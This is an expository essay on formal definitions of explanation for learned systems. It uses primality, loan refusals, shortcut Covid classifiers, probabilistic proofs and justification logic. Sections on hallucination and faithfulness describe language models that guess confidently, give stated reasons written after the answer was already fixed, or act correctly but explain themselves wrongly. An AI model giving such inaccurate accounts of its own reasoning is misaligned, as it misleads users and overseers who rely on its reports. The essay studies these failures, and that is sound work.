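# Formal definitions of explanation for learned systems, and what separates a correct answer from a justified one

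## Correct answers, proofs and explanations

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Examples include credit-scoring models and the large language models behind chatbots. Such a system can give a correct answer even when nobody can show that it is correct or say why. Work on formal definitions of explanation tries to address this problem. An explanation here is an argument that shows why a claim holds, not only that it holds. A formal definition states exactly what such an argument must contain, so that someone else can check whether a given argument qualifies.

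Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, trace explainable AI to the expert systems of the 1970s. According to Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, it became a research field of its own in 2016, when the US defence research agency DARPA began to fund a programme on it. The vocabulary never settled, and Sokol and Flach list seventeen terms, including "transparency" and "rationalisation", that authors often use interchangeably.

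### What training rewards

Engineers train a system by repeatedly feeding it examples, comparing each output with the one they wanted, and using a procedure to adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that the next output scores a little better. After many rounds, the weights hold whatever mixture of patterns raised the score. Researchers call the trained program a model.

In its basic form, the score depends only on the output. A program that answers "not prime" for every whole number scores 75 percent on the numbers from 1 to 100, because only 25 of them are prime. (A prime is a whole number above 1 that has no divisors except 1 and itself.) On the numbers up to 1,000, it scores 83 percent. The program does no arithmetic, but its score from 1 to 100 is the same as that of a program that tests for divisors and gets a quarter of its answers wrong, so the score alone can't distinguish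 them.

Scores can also favour guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores higher on average than an admission of ignorance. Afroogh and colleagues attribute the confident falsehoods of language models, which researchers call hallucinations, to training and evaluation that reward guesses in this way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) goes further and argues that training objectives would lead to errors even if the training data contained none. One of its examples is DeepSeek-V3, an open language model with some 600 billion weights. The model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts at the same question, although the question asked for a reply only if the model knew the answer.

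Access to a model's internals does not supply the missing reasons for its answers. Sokol and Flach, following the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, distinguish systems that are opaque because their owners keep them secret from systems that are opaque because they are too complex for any human to follow. Publishing the weights removes only the secrecy. Each operation in a network is simple arithmetic that anyone could check, but there are too many operations for a person to follow as a whole. Dowek (2023), in *Explanation*, describes the same difficulty in a computed weather forecast, where every step seems to contain a bit of explanation but nobody can put the bits together.

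Some training methods are designed to spread computation across a network's units. Freiesleben and König (2023) point out in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, penalises reliance on any single unit. They add that a unit that activates when a picture contains a wing may matter very little, because removing it can leave the network's classification of birds almost unchanged. Anthropic's interpretability researchers write of large language models, on the company's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

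### One answer in four forms

Suppose a user asks a language model whether 91 is prime, and the model correctly outputs "91 is not prime". If the model outputs nothing else, the user can rely only on its record with similar questions to judge whether the answer is right. The answer also doesn't explain why 91 is not prime. Logicians have developed a separate logic for the difference between knowing that something is true and knowing why it is true.

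Now suppose that the model adds "7 × 13 = 91". This equation is a certificate, which is extra data that makes the answer quick to check. The user can verify that the product is right and that both factors are larger than 1, without trusting the model or knowing how it found them.

Checking a certificate matters because a false one can look just like a true one. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) records a case in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model but now long out of date, wrongly said that 9,677 was not prime and gave the factorisation 13 × 745. That product is 9,685. In a separate conversation, the same model correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. One multiplication exposes the error, and a reader who skips it gains nothing over the bare answer.

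The model might instead have added a bad reason, such as "the digits of 91 add up to 10, and 10 is not prime". The digits of 19, 37 and 73 also add up to 10, and all three are prime, so a user who adopts the rule will wrongly conclude that 73 is not prime. A grader who looks only at the final answer will still mark this reply as right.

An explanation of why 91 is not prime does more than the certificate, because it applies a general rule. For any whole numbers a and b, a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b), so a² − b² is not prime whenever both factors are larger than 1. Since 91 = 10² − 3², its factors are 7 and 13. The same rule shows that 9,991, which is 100² − 3², equals 97 × 103, with no search for factors. Dowek distinguishes explanations from mere proofs by this kind of step through a general rule. In Dowek's view, the long multiplication 7,678 × 3,706 = 28,454,668 proves its result but does not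 explain it. Explanation in this sense comes in degrees, and the one for 91 is modest because it leaves open why 91 is a difference of two squares.

An answer is justified, not just correct, when it comes with grounds that someone else can check. The factorisation and the argument from squares both justify the answer about 91, but the argument from digits does not.

### Proof, formal proof and Lean

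A proof is a finite chain of steps, each allowed by stated rules, that ends in the claim. The chain for 91 is short: 7 × 13 = 91, so 7 divides 91; 7 is neither 1 nor 91; a prime has no such divisor; therefore 91 is not prime. The only part that takes effort to find is the certificate, 7 × 13. A proof that 97 is prime has no factor to display. The simplest one checks that 2, 3, 5 and 7 do not divide 97, which is enough because any factorisation of 97 into smaller numbers would have to include one below 10.

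Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary prose and leave small steps to the reader. A formal proof includes every step, written in a language with exact rules, so that a program can check it. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013, is one such language. Its users can search for a proof with other programs, including learned systems, and a small core program called the kernel then checks each step in the same way regardless of where the proof came from. A person still has to read the formal statement to check that it matches the intended question, because the kernel cannot check this.

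The verifier is whoever or whatever does the checking, such as Lean's kernel or a user who works out 7 × 13 by hand.

### Four things to explain

Anyone who asks for an explanation has to decide first what they want explained. Philosophers call this the explanandum, and Freiesleben and König trace much of the confusion in explainable AI to authors who leave it unclear. With a learned system there are at least four candidates:

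- (a) why the model gave this output;
- (b) why the output is true of the world;
- (c) why the whole model behaves as it does over many inputs;
- (d) which reasoning produced the output.

The program that always replies "not prime" shows how these differ. It gives that reply for 91 because it gives it for every number (a). The reply is true because 91 is 7 × 13, a fact that appears nowhere in the program (b). The program is right for 75 of the first hundred numbers because it always gives this reply and those 75 are not prime (c). It does no reasoning about 91 (d).

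People most often confuse (a) and (b). Sokol and Flach cite Biran and McKeown's earlier proposal to reserve "explanation" for the reason behind a prediction and "justification" for "why we should believe that the prediction is correct". Freiesleben and König similarly distinguish the actual reasons for a decision from good reasons for it. One can tell which of the two someone is asking about by checking whether the question still has an answer when the output is false. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) notes that in science, both the explanation and the thing explained must be true. GPT-4's output that 9,677 is not prime was false, so there is no answer to why 9,677 is not prime, but there is still an answer to why GPT-4 produced that output.

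Question (c) differs from (a) in scope. A single output may depend on a few input values, and one formal approach looks for the smallest set of values that guarantees the prediction. Such a set can be exactly right for one input without showing how the model treats others.

The difference between (a) and (d) is harder to see. Two programs could both classify every number up to 100 correctly, one by looking up a stored table and the other by trial division. Their outputs agree on every input, so any account of how output depends on input fits both equally well. Only an account of the computation distinguishes them. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) makes the related point that one input and its output can have several satisfactory explanations. Question (d) is about what actually happened, so incompatible answers to it cannot all be right.

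Asking a model for its reasons does not settle (d), because researchers still have to test whether a stated reason is faithful, meaning that it matches the computation behind the answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues that a true account of how an output arose would have to refer to the training data, the weights or the activations (the intermediate values inside the network), whereas a language model asked for its reasons produces more text. The order in which a model writes can also count against its stated reason. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* found that, in its experiments, GPT-4 and ChatGPT committed to "yes" or "no" in the first word or word fragment more than 95 percent of the time, so the supporting argument came afterwards. The title of the 2024 paper is probably too strong, though, because Anthropic reported evidence in October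 2025 that language models can introspect on their internal states.

### A refused loan

A credit decision can come with a complete answer to (a) and no answer to (b). In an example from Dowek, a bank clerk tells a customer that the bank rejects all applications without a guarantor, and that this application has none. The refusal follows logically from the rule and the facts, so the clerk has fully explained why it happened. But the customer has not learned whether people without guarantors fail to repay. Dowek notes that a rule about applicants' eye colour would explain a refusal just as well and be just as transparent.

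US credit law requires roughly this kind of answer. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes official comments on the rule that governs refusal notices. Under its *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender that uses a scoring system must disclose the actual reasons for a refusal, such as "age of automobile", even if their relationship to creditworthiness may not be clear to the applicant. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can simply state "length of residence".

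Even (a) can be unattainable when the scoring system is a complex model. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) warned that some models make it difficult or impossible to identify the specific reasons accurately, and that lenders still had to give them. The agency withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*).

Even when a model's reasons are available, they can still mislead anyone who reads them as facts about borrowers. Afroogh and colleagues describe a model in which age has no direct relationship with default. Suppose that thrifty people repay their loans, and that savings reflect both thrift and how long a person has had to save. A model that uses age to adjust the savings figure will predict better, and age will rightly appear among the factors behind its output. An applicant can then be told correctly that their age counted, even though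 people their age do not default more often.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that the choice between the two questions changes how much credit each input gets under Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides the credit for an output among the inputs. The method reveals the inputs one by one, records how the expected output shifts, and averages over all possible orders. The result depends on how one fills in the inputs not yet revealed. The "observational" version uses their correlations with the revealed inputs, while the "interventional" version ignores those correlations. For a linear model, which multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight βᵢ and adds up the results, the interventional credit is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where μᵢ is the input's average value. An input that the model does not use has βᵢ = 0 and gets no credit. The observational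 version can give credit to such an input. In a model of five-year mortality trained without body mass index, it gave body mass index a share because body mass index correlates with inputs that the model did use.

Chen and colleagues used data from the lending site LendingClub to train a model that predicts loan default. They ranked each applicant's features by each version, then changed as many as ten of them, in ranked order, to the average value. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted odds of default far more, so it is the better guide for an applicant who wants a different output from this model. The experiment measured only the model's predictions, so it gives no evidence that these changes would make the applicant more likely to repay.

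The applicant's purpose matters too. Freiesleben and König observe that age is useless in advice on how to get the loan next time, because nobody can become younger, but may be what an applicant needs to contest the refusal as discriminatory. Both are uses of an answer to (a). An answer to (b) would need evidence about borrowers, and here the lender is worse placed than the user who asked about 91, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

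| Question | Kind of argument that answers it |
|---|---|
| (a) Why did the model give this output? | An argument about how the output depends on the input, such as a set of input values that guarantees it |
| (b) Why is the output true of the world? | In mathematics, a proof, preferably through a general rule; elsewhere, causal evidence about the world |
| (c) Why does the whole model behave as it does over many inputs? | A proof about the network over a stated range of inputs, or a heuristic argument, which gives a best estimate and no guarantee |
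| (d) Which reasoning produced the output? | Evidence about the computation itself, including experiments that alter a step and observe whether the answer changes |

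## Deciding what a correct answer without a proof entitles you to believe

Most answers from learned systems come without a certificate. A doctor who sees "Covid-19 positive" on a screen can't check it with a simple calculation, and may have only the system's results on earlier patients to go on. Philosophers and logicians distinguish between knowing that a claim is true, being able to prove it, and knowing why it is true. Most people who know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true could not prove it. Someone who works through a long multiplication has proved the result but, on Dowek's definition, has not explained it.

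### Correct by luck

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* sets out the traditional definition of knowledge, under which a person knows that P if and only if P is true, the person believes P, and the person is justified in believing P. The third condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses.

Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, argued that a justified belief can still be true by luck. In one case, retold in 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Gettier Problem and the Definition of Knowledge* (2014), Smith has good evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is true and well supported, but the support has nothing to do with what makes it true. According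 to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier problems* (2005), almost all epistemologists deny that beliefs of this kind are knowledge.

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, applies the problem to a classifier that detects Covid-19 in chest X-rays, based on a real experiment. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks using the same approach as several recent papers. The Covid-positive images came from an online collection and the negative ones from a single US hospital, so the networks could use any difference between the two sources to tell positive images from negative ones. They did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee then edited images by hand and found that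 the predicted odds of Covid rose when they swapped in the style of left-or-right marker more common in positive images, or moved the shoulders to the top edge of the picture.

Suppose such a marker tips the output to "positive" for a patient who does have Covid. The doctor, who has seen only the model's excellent test results, now has a well-supported true belief. But the same marker on a healthy patient's X-ray might have led the doctor to believe that patient had Covid too.

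Vandenburgh notes that in Gettier's cases Smith reasons well in odd circumstances, whereas here the luck is part of the method. This makes the case more like a belief based only on statistics. If one company runs 80 percent of a city's buses, a court that blames it for every unexplained bus crash may be right four times in five, but the percentage is no evidence about who caused any particular crash. Background statistics alone can also give a program a good record, as they do for the one that always replies "not prime".

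Many epistemologists also require safety, meaning that the person could not easily have been wrong. The belief must be true in all nearby situations in which the person would still hold it. Someone who reads 8:14 from a stopped clock at 8:14 has a true but unsafe belief, because a minute later they would have read the same time and been wrong. DeGrave and colleagues were in effect searching for such nearby failures when they edited images.

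A model can be safe without ignoring every irrelevant input. Vandenburgh gives the example of a program that must report whether x is 0 or 1. It computes z = x + 0.3xy, where y is also 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if z is above 0.5. When both inputs are 1, an analysis of the output would reasonably list y as a contributor, but changing y never changes the answer. Finding an irrelevant feature in an analysis is therefore a reason to test further, but it doesn't prove that the model is unsafe. The safety condition is also hard to apply mechanically, because nobody has an exact measure of which situations count as "nearby". Moving a patient a few centimetres changes many pixels, although any radiologist would call the two situations similar.

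*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes a related kind of luck, in which AI systems act correctly but explain their actions incorrectly. Researchers have since measured how often correct answers come from flawed reasoning.

### Reliability as a justification

One reply is that the doctor never needed the classifier's reasons. Alvin Goldman's theory of reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true results, even if the believer cannot describe the process. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, adapted the theory to computer simulations, which run through too many steps for any person to check. Their version, computational reliabilism, holds that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable simulation.

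Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence for reliability: checks of the program against its mathematics and against measurements, agreement among differently built models, a history of successful and failed uses, and expert knowledge. They also require each source to be reliable itself. This raises the question of where the chain of reliable processes ends, which they say they cannot answer.

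Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and denies that accuracy alone is enough to justify belief. The main example is a network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals, with about 95 percent accuracy. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48 percent, so the original result was not just memorisation. Durán holds that the network's output still does not justify believing that a person is a criminal, because criminality is a social and legal category and the network has no connection to any accepted account of it.

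The verdict is plausible, but it fits awkwardly with defining a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time. If the network sorted new faces correctly 95 percent of the time, it would seem to qualify. Durán may well be right to doubt that the accuracy would hold on larger and more varied data. But to require a link to accepted science is to require a reason why the method should work, and a track record cannot provide one.

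*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) argues more modestly that reliability gives a user "defeasible reasons" to act on an output, reasons that further information can overturn.

### What a track record leaves open

A track record is an average over many cases, so it may not show how likely a particular answer is to be correct. Suppose 2 percent of patients have a disease, and a classifier is right for 95 percent of those who have it and 95 percent of those who don't. Among 1,000 patients, it flags 19 of the 20 who are ill and 49 of the 980 who are well. Only 19 of its 68 positive outputs, or 28 percent, are correct, although it is right for 95 percent of patients overall. A doctor who believes every positive output because of the overall figure will be wrong about most of them.

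Choosing a narrower group doesn't always settle the matter. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) considers a doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic system. Computational reliabilism suggests deferring to whichever is more reliable. But the system may do better across the whole population while the doctor does better among local patients, or among patients with a particular disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison over the other. Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally, and suggests that this is why IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had difficulties in South Korea and Denmark after its use in the United States.

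Inputs can also change after testing. Vandenburgh imagines a detector that separates Covid patients from healthy ones but labels SARS as Covid. The detector is reliable where SARS is rare, but in a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct Covid diagnoses are unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS instead. Goldman's fake-barn case has the same structure. A driver looks at a real barn in an area full of façades that look exactly like barns. The driver's eyesight is as good as ever and the driver correctly believes it is a barn, but most philosophers who discuss the case deny that this is knowledge.

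Such shifts are routine for learned systems. Hatherley's examples include a hospital that replaces its records software and a celebrity's diagnosis that leads many more people to get tested. The usual remedy is to retrain the model, but the existing track record covers only the old version. The updated model may give a different diagnosis for the same inputs, and the newer diagnosis is not necessarily right.

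Technical methods can address some of this. *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning* (2019) applies the definition of knowledge as justified true belief to a classifier, and divides its possible inputs into regions of trust, confusion and extrapolation. A warning that an input is unlike the training data would help in the SARS hospital only if SARS images differ from that data in ways the classifier can detect. It would not help with shortcuts that also appear in new data. DeGrave and colleagues found that patient positioning differed in the same way in both of their datasets, so a model could rely on it and still pass a test on outside data.

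### A test with a known error rate

Primality testing can provide evidence that falls short of proof but has a known error rate. Dividing by every candidate factor takes far too long for a number with hundreds of digits. The Miller–Rabin test, which Gary Miller and Michael Rabin developed between 1976 and 1980, instead checks for a sign that the number is composite (not prime).

To test whether an odd number n is prime, we write n − 1 as 2ˢ × d with d odd and pick a random base a between 1 and n − 1. We compute the remainder of aᵈ on division by n, then square it up to s − 1 times, taking the remainder on division by n each time. If n is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is n − 1. If neither happens, n is certainly composite, and a is called a witness.

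For n = 91, n − 1 is 2 × 45, so the test needs only the remainder when a⁴⁵ is divided by 91. With a = 2 the remainder is 57, which is neither 1 nor 90, so 91 is composite. This proves that 91 has factors without finding any. With a = 10, however, 91 passes the test, because 10³ is one less than 11 × 91 and so 10⁴⁵ leaves remainder 90. Of the 90 possible bases, 72 are witnesses and 18 are not.

Rabin proved that for any odd composite number, at least three quarters of the bases are witnesses. An odd composite therefore passes one random round with probability at most 1/4, and 20 independent rounds with probability at most 1/4²⁰, or about 9 in 10¹³.

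This is the probability that a composite number passes. It is not the probability that a number which has passed is composite. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, connects the two with Bayes' theorem. Since a prime always passes, the odds after k rounds satisfy

odds(composite : prime, after passing) ≤ (1/4ᵏ) × odds(composite : prime, before testing).

Roughly 1 in 355 odd numbers of 1,024 bits is prime. The odds that a randomly chosen one is composite therefore start at 354 to 1, and after it passes 20 rounds of testing they are at most about 3 in 10¹⁰. That is still tiny, but it is some 350 times the bound on the chance that a composite passes all 20 rounds. If the number came from a source that produces 10¹³ composites for every prime, the same 20 passes would leave odds of up to 9 to 1 that it is composite. More rounds solve the problem with little extra computation,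 because every ten divide the bound by about a million.

A classifier's accuracy is an average over the inputs in a test set, so it may not hold when the inputs change. Rabin's bound, by contrast, holds for every odd composite because the randomness is in the tester's choice of bases. The source of the integer being tested affects only the prior odds that it is prime.

Easwaran also contrasts the test with the evidence that had convinced most mathematicians of the Riemann hypothesis by 2009, without a proof. They had found no counterexample, and the hypothesis connected many separate areas of mathematics. But nobody could say how likely this evidence would have been if the hypothesis were false.

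### Whether such evidence is as good as proof

Mathematicians do not accept 20 passes of a probabilistic primality test as a proof that a number is prime. The philosopher Don Fallis has argued since 1997 that they have no good reason, as far as truth or knowledge is concerned, to refuse. As Easwaran summarises the case, the reason can't be certainty, because long proofs are less certain than the test. The classification of the finite simple groups, a central theorem of algebra, runs to around 10,000 pages, no single person has followed all of it, and it almost certainly contains invalid steps. Nor can the reason be that a deductive proof guarantees its conclusion if nobody made a mistake, because mathematicians also accept proofs with gaps. When Gödel first published his second incompleteness theorem, he only outlined an essential part of the argument, and a full proof took decades to appear.

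Easwaran grants all this and proposes a different reason, transferability. A proof is transferable if a relevant expert can become convinced of the conclusion just by considering its steps, without trusting its author. A record of a Miller–Rabin test is not transferable. For example, 91 passes the test for exactly eighteen bases, and someone could send a colleague only those. The colleague could verify every calculation and still be wrong to believe that 91 is prime, because the argument depends on how the sender chose the bases, which the calculations do not show. A finding that a number is composite does transfer, since anyone who computes the remainder when 2⁴⁵ is divided by 91 can see that 91 is composite.

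Fallis replied in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* that the community's shared goals do matter, but that the goals transferability serves do not explain a complete rejection of probabilistic proofs. D'Alessandro points out in *Transferable and Fixable Proofs* that some proofs mathematicians accept contain mistakes that other experts can repair without significant new mathematics. A careful reader could hardly be convinced by the faulty steps alone, so transferability may be too strict a requirement even for ordinary proofs.

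The disagreement matters less for a single user than it seems, because Easwaran's point is about what one person can pass on to another. Easwaran does not count non-transferability as a defect for an individual deciding what to believe. A user who draws the bases personally and runs enough rounds has excellent grounds for belief, while one who receives only the report "passed 20 rounds" has to trust the reporter. Zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier without revealing why a claim is true, use the same difference by letting the verifier choose random challenges.

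### Naming the justification

Standard logics of knowledge cannot represent these differences. They treat a person as knowing a claim if it is true in every situation that the person cannot rule out, and the grounds do not appear in the formula. Justification logic, which began with Sergei Artemov's work on mathematical proofs in the 1990s, adds them. Its basic formula is t:φ, which means that t is a justification for φ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic* (2011) gives the central rule, called application:

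s:(φ → ψ) → (t:φ → [s·t]:ψ).

If s justifies "if φ then ψ" and t justifies φ, then the combination s·t justifies ψ. For example, let t be the calculation 7 × 13 = 91, which justifies "7 divides 91", and let s be the argument that if 7 divides 91, then 91 is not prime. Then s·t justifies "91 is not prime" and records where that conclusion came from.

The notation distinguishes between claims that are true in all the same situations. Fermat's Last Theorem and 0 = 0 are both provable, so they are logically equivalent, but a proof of 0 = 0 is not a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The notation also distinguishes good from bad grounds for the same claim. In a variant of the barn case, the area has fake barns but no fake red ones, and the driver sees a red barn. Let u be the driver's general impression of a barn, v the impression of a red barn, and a the logical fact that a red barn is a barn. The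 driver has two justifications for "that is a barn", u and a·v, and only the second amounts to knowledge. A doctor who has both a laboratory result and the output of a shortcut-prone classifier is in a similar position.

A justification in this sense need not be an explanation. *A Logic of Knowing Why* (Xu, Wang and Studer, 2016) points out that the length of a flagpole's shadow can justify a belief about the pole's height, but does not explain why the pole is that tall.

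### One explanation for every situation

Xu and colleagues define knowing why by the order of two quantifiers. Write K for "in every situation the person cannot rule out" and ∃t for "there is an explanation t". The two formulas to compare are:

- K∃t (t explains φ): in every such situation something explains φ, but it may be a different thing in each.
- ∃t K(t explains φ): a single t explains φ in all of them.

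The first formula describes someone who knows that φ has an explanation. The second describes someone who knows why φ holds, provided that φ is also true in all the situations.

Suppose a loan applicant knows that the bank refused the application but not whether the cause was a missing guarantor or a short employment history. The refusal has an explanation in either case, so the applicant knows that something explains it. But no single explanation holds in both cases, so the applicant does not know why the bank refused. If the clerk rules out employment history, only the missing guarantor remains, and the applicant knows why.

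The applicant cannot get around this by answering "one or the other". Many justification logics allow that answer because they include an operation that merges s and t into s + t, which justifies whatever either of them justifies. Xu and colleagues leave the operation out because, with it, anyone who faced finitely many situations, each with some explanation, would automatically know why. They compare this to explaining a theorem by saying that one of the possible proofs up to a certain length works.

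Knowing why something is true implies knowing that it is true, but you can know that something is true without knowing why, even when it is a truth of logic. A logical truth holds in every situation, so the standard theory counts everyone as knowing it. The same rule for knowing why would require an explanation that also holds in every situation, which the definition does not guarantee. Xu and colleagues guarantee one only for a chosen set of self-evident truths, such as "if φ and ψ, then φ". If a program confirms that a formula with 20 variables is true under all 1,048,576 combinations of true and false, its user can know that the formula is a logical truth without knowing why.

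The definition takes as given which things explain which claims, so it cannot distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Under one of its rules, a person who knows why φ holds and why φ implies ψ also knows why ψ holds. This rule fails for causal explanations. Someone who knows why a pole's shadow has its length, and why that length implies the pole's height, would count as knowing why the pole is that tall. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest replacing the ordinary "if … then" with a causal one.

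A person can also hold the right explanation without understanding it. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (Kim, 2018) gives the example of a child whose mother, a climate scientist, says that the world has warmed because of greenhouse gases. The child may know why it has warmed but can only repeat the sentence. Kim proposes testing understanding with what-if questions, such as what would have happened if greenhouse gas concentrations had not risen, and varying the questions to exclude lucky answers. *Providing personalized Explanations* (Luo, Studer and Dastani, 2023) uses a stricter condition from justification logic, under which listeners understand an explanation only if they have a justification for every premise and every step. An engineer may therefore understand an explanation that a patient does not.

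### Truths that a system cannot prove

A correct answer may have no proof within a fixed set of rules. Gödel showed in 1931 that some true statements of arithmetic cannot be proved in any given formal system that is consistent, contains enough arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can list. His second theorem showed that one such statement is that the system is consistent. A stronger system may prove that statement, but it will have unprovable truths of its own.

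This is rarely why a learned system's answer lacks a proof. Whether a particular number is prime, for instance, can always be proved or disproved by a finite calculation. Usually we lack the time to carry out the calculation, or a shorter argument to replace it.

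## Writing an explanation as a proof from a general rule

Mathematicians distinguish proofs that explain their results from proofs that merely prove them, as D'Alessandro notes in *Explanation in Mathematics*. They usually judge this case by case. Dowek wanted a formal definition of explanation because banks and other institutions now delegate decisions to computers. People can agree informally on what counts as an explanation, but a program that must give one with every decision needs a definition a programmer can write down.

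One reason to tie explanations to general rules is ethical. A customer who knows the rule behind a bank's refusal can check whether the bank applies it to everyone, and can improve their next application.

### Four proofs that explain nothing

The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. If the theorem were false, there would be a smallest map that needs five colours. Appel and Haken showed that this map would have to contain at least one of 1,482 configurations, which are particular arrangements of neighbouring regions. They also showed that each configuration is reducible, meaning that it cannot occur in a smallest counterexample, so no counterexample exists.

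*The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of reducibility, a region with only three neighbours. Removing the region from a smallest counterexample leaves a smaller map, which must have a four-colouring because it is too small to be a counterexample. The region can then go back in with a colour that none of its neighbours use. This argument is easy to follow, but the paper's 1,482 configurations are more complicated, and a computer had to check them one by one.

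In Dowek's view, the check proves that all of them are reducible but does not explain why. It is as if someone drew 1,482 triangles and found each time that the perpendicular bisectors of the three sides met at a single point. We would want an explanation, and for triangles there is one. The point where the bisectors of AB and BC meet is equally far from A and B, and from B and C. It is therefore equally far from A and C, so it lies on the third bisector.

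Later proofs of the four colour theorem have not removed the case checks. Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas reduced the number of configurations to 633 in 1997. Inoue and colleagues use more than 8,200 because they prove a stronger result, that the number of separate places where one can simplify a map grows in proportion to the map's size. They write that every correct proof so far has relied on a computer for checks that people could not realistically do by hand. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) counts the theorem among the solved problems that mathematicians keep returning to, sometimes because a proof gives no deeper insight into why the result is true. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Has Haunted Mathematicians for Decades* (2026), some experts still suspect that a short proof exists.

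Dowek's second example is a weather program that forecasts 19°C in Tokyo tomorrow. Its computation proves what the temperature will be in an imaginary world whose axioms are the equations of the forecasting model. Only a comparison with past measurements can show how closely that world matches ours. The third example is a program that labels a new picture "dog" because it is closer on average to stored dog pictures than to stored cat pictures. Every stored picture contributes a little to the result, but the program gives no reason that mentions ears or a muzzle. The last example is the long multiplication 7678 × 3706 = 28454668.

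For the four colour theorem, mathematicians have a general statement, that all 1,482 configurations are reducible, but they lack a single argument that covers them all. For the forecast, the dog and the multiplication, nobody has even a general statement to prove. Dowek suggests what might be one for the weather, that it often rains in Strasbourg the day after it rains in Paris because of the prevailing west winds. If this rule were reliable, it would explain rain in Strasbourg, but numerical forecasts are more accurate.

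### A row of fours

Some multiplications do seem to need explaining. Long multiplication proves that 12345679 × 36 = 444444444, but a reader will wonder why every digit is a 4. Dowek starts from the fact that 36 is 9 × 4:

1. 12345679 × 9 = 111111111.
2. Multiply both sides by n: for any digit n from 1 to 9, 12345679 × 9 × n = 111111111 × n.
3. Set n = 4: 12345679 × 36 = 444444444.

Lewis Carroll used the general statement for a trick at children's parties. A child who named 7 had to multiply 12345679 by 63, and got 777777777.

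The second step is generic, meaning it works the same way for every n and never uses the fact that n is 4. One could also establish the general statement with nine separate multiplications, but the reader would then see no common reason for the nine results.

This explanation is partial, because it takes 12345679 × 9 = 111111111 for granted. To explain that, Dowek divides 111111111 by 9 using long division. After n digits of the answer, the remainder is n. Bringing down the next 1 gives 10n + 1, which equals 9n + (n + 1), so the next digit is n and the next remainder is n + 1. The digits therefore run from 0 up to 7. At the last step n is 8, and the pattern would give a digit of 8 and a remainder of 9, but 9 goes into 81 exactly 9 times. The final digit is therefore 9 instead of 8, which is why 12345679 has no 8 in it.

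The argument does not depend on base 10. In base 8, for instance, 123457 × 7 = 1111111, and the missing digit is 6. Dowek holds that a more general intermediate statement makes a proof more explanatory.

### The definition as a cut

This pattern has a name in proof theory, the branch of logic that studies proofs as objects. Below, A[x] is a claim about x, and π[x] is a proof of it that assumes nothing special about x.

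```
  π[x]
  A[x]
---------  ∀-introduction
 ∀x A[x]
---------  ∀-elimination
  A[t]
```

The first rule, ∀-introduction, allows the step from a generic proof of A[x] to "A holds for every x". The second, ∀-elimination, allows the step from that general claim to the same claim about one particular thing t. Carroll's trick uses the first rule to reach "for every digit n" and the second to reach n = 4. A cut is a step in a proof where an intermediate claim is proved and then used. A proof that introduces the universal quantifier "for every" and immediately eliminates it is a cut on that quantifier. In the first version of Dowek's definition, an explanation of a statement is a proof of it that is a cut on the universal quantifier.

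The detour is never logically necessary, because replacing x with t throughout π[x] gives π[t], a direct proof of A[t]. In the example, this means multiplying both sides of 12345679 × 9 = 111111111 by 4 without mentioning n. The conclusion is the same, but the proof no longer shows that 4 could have been any digit.

Gerhard Gentzen proved a much more general result in the 1930s. He showed that every proof in his system can be rewritten without the cut rule, which extends *modus ponens*, the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part II* (2010) says that in some cases a cut is a form of abstraction, so a proof with more cuts is more abstract.

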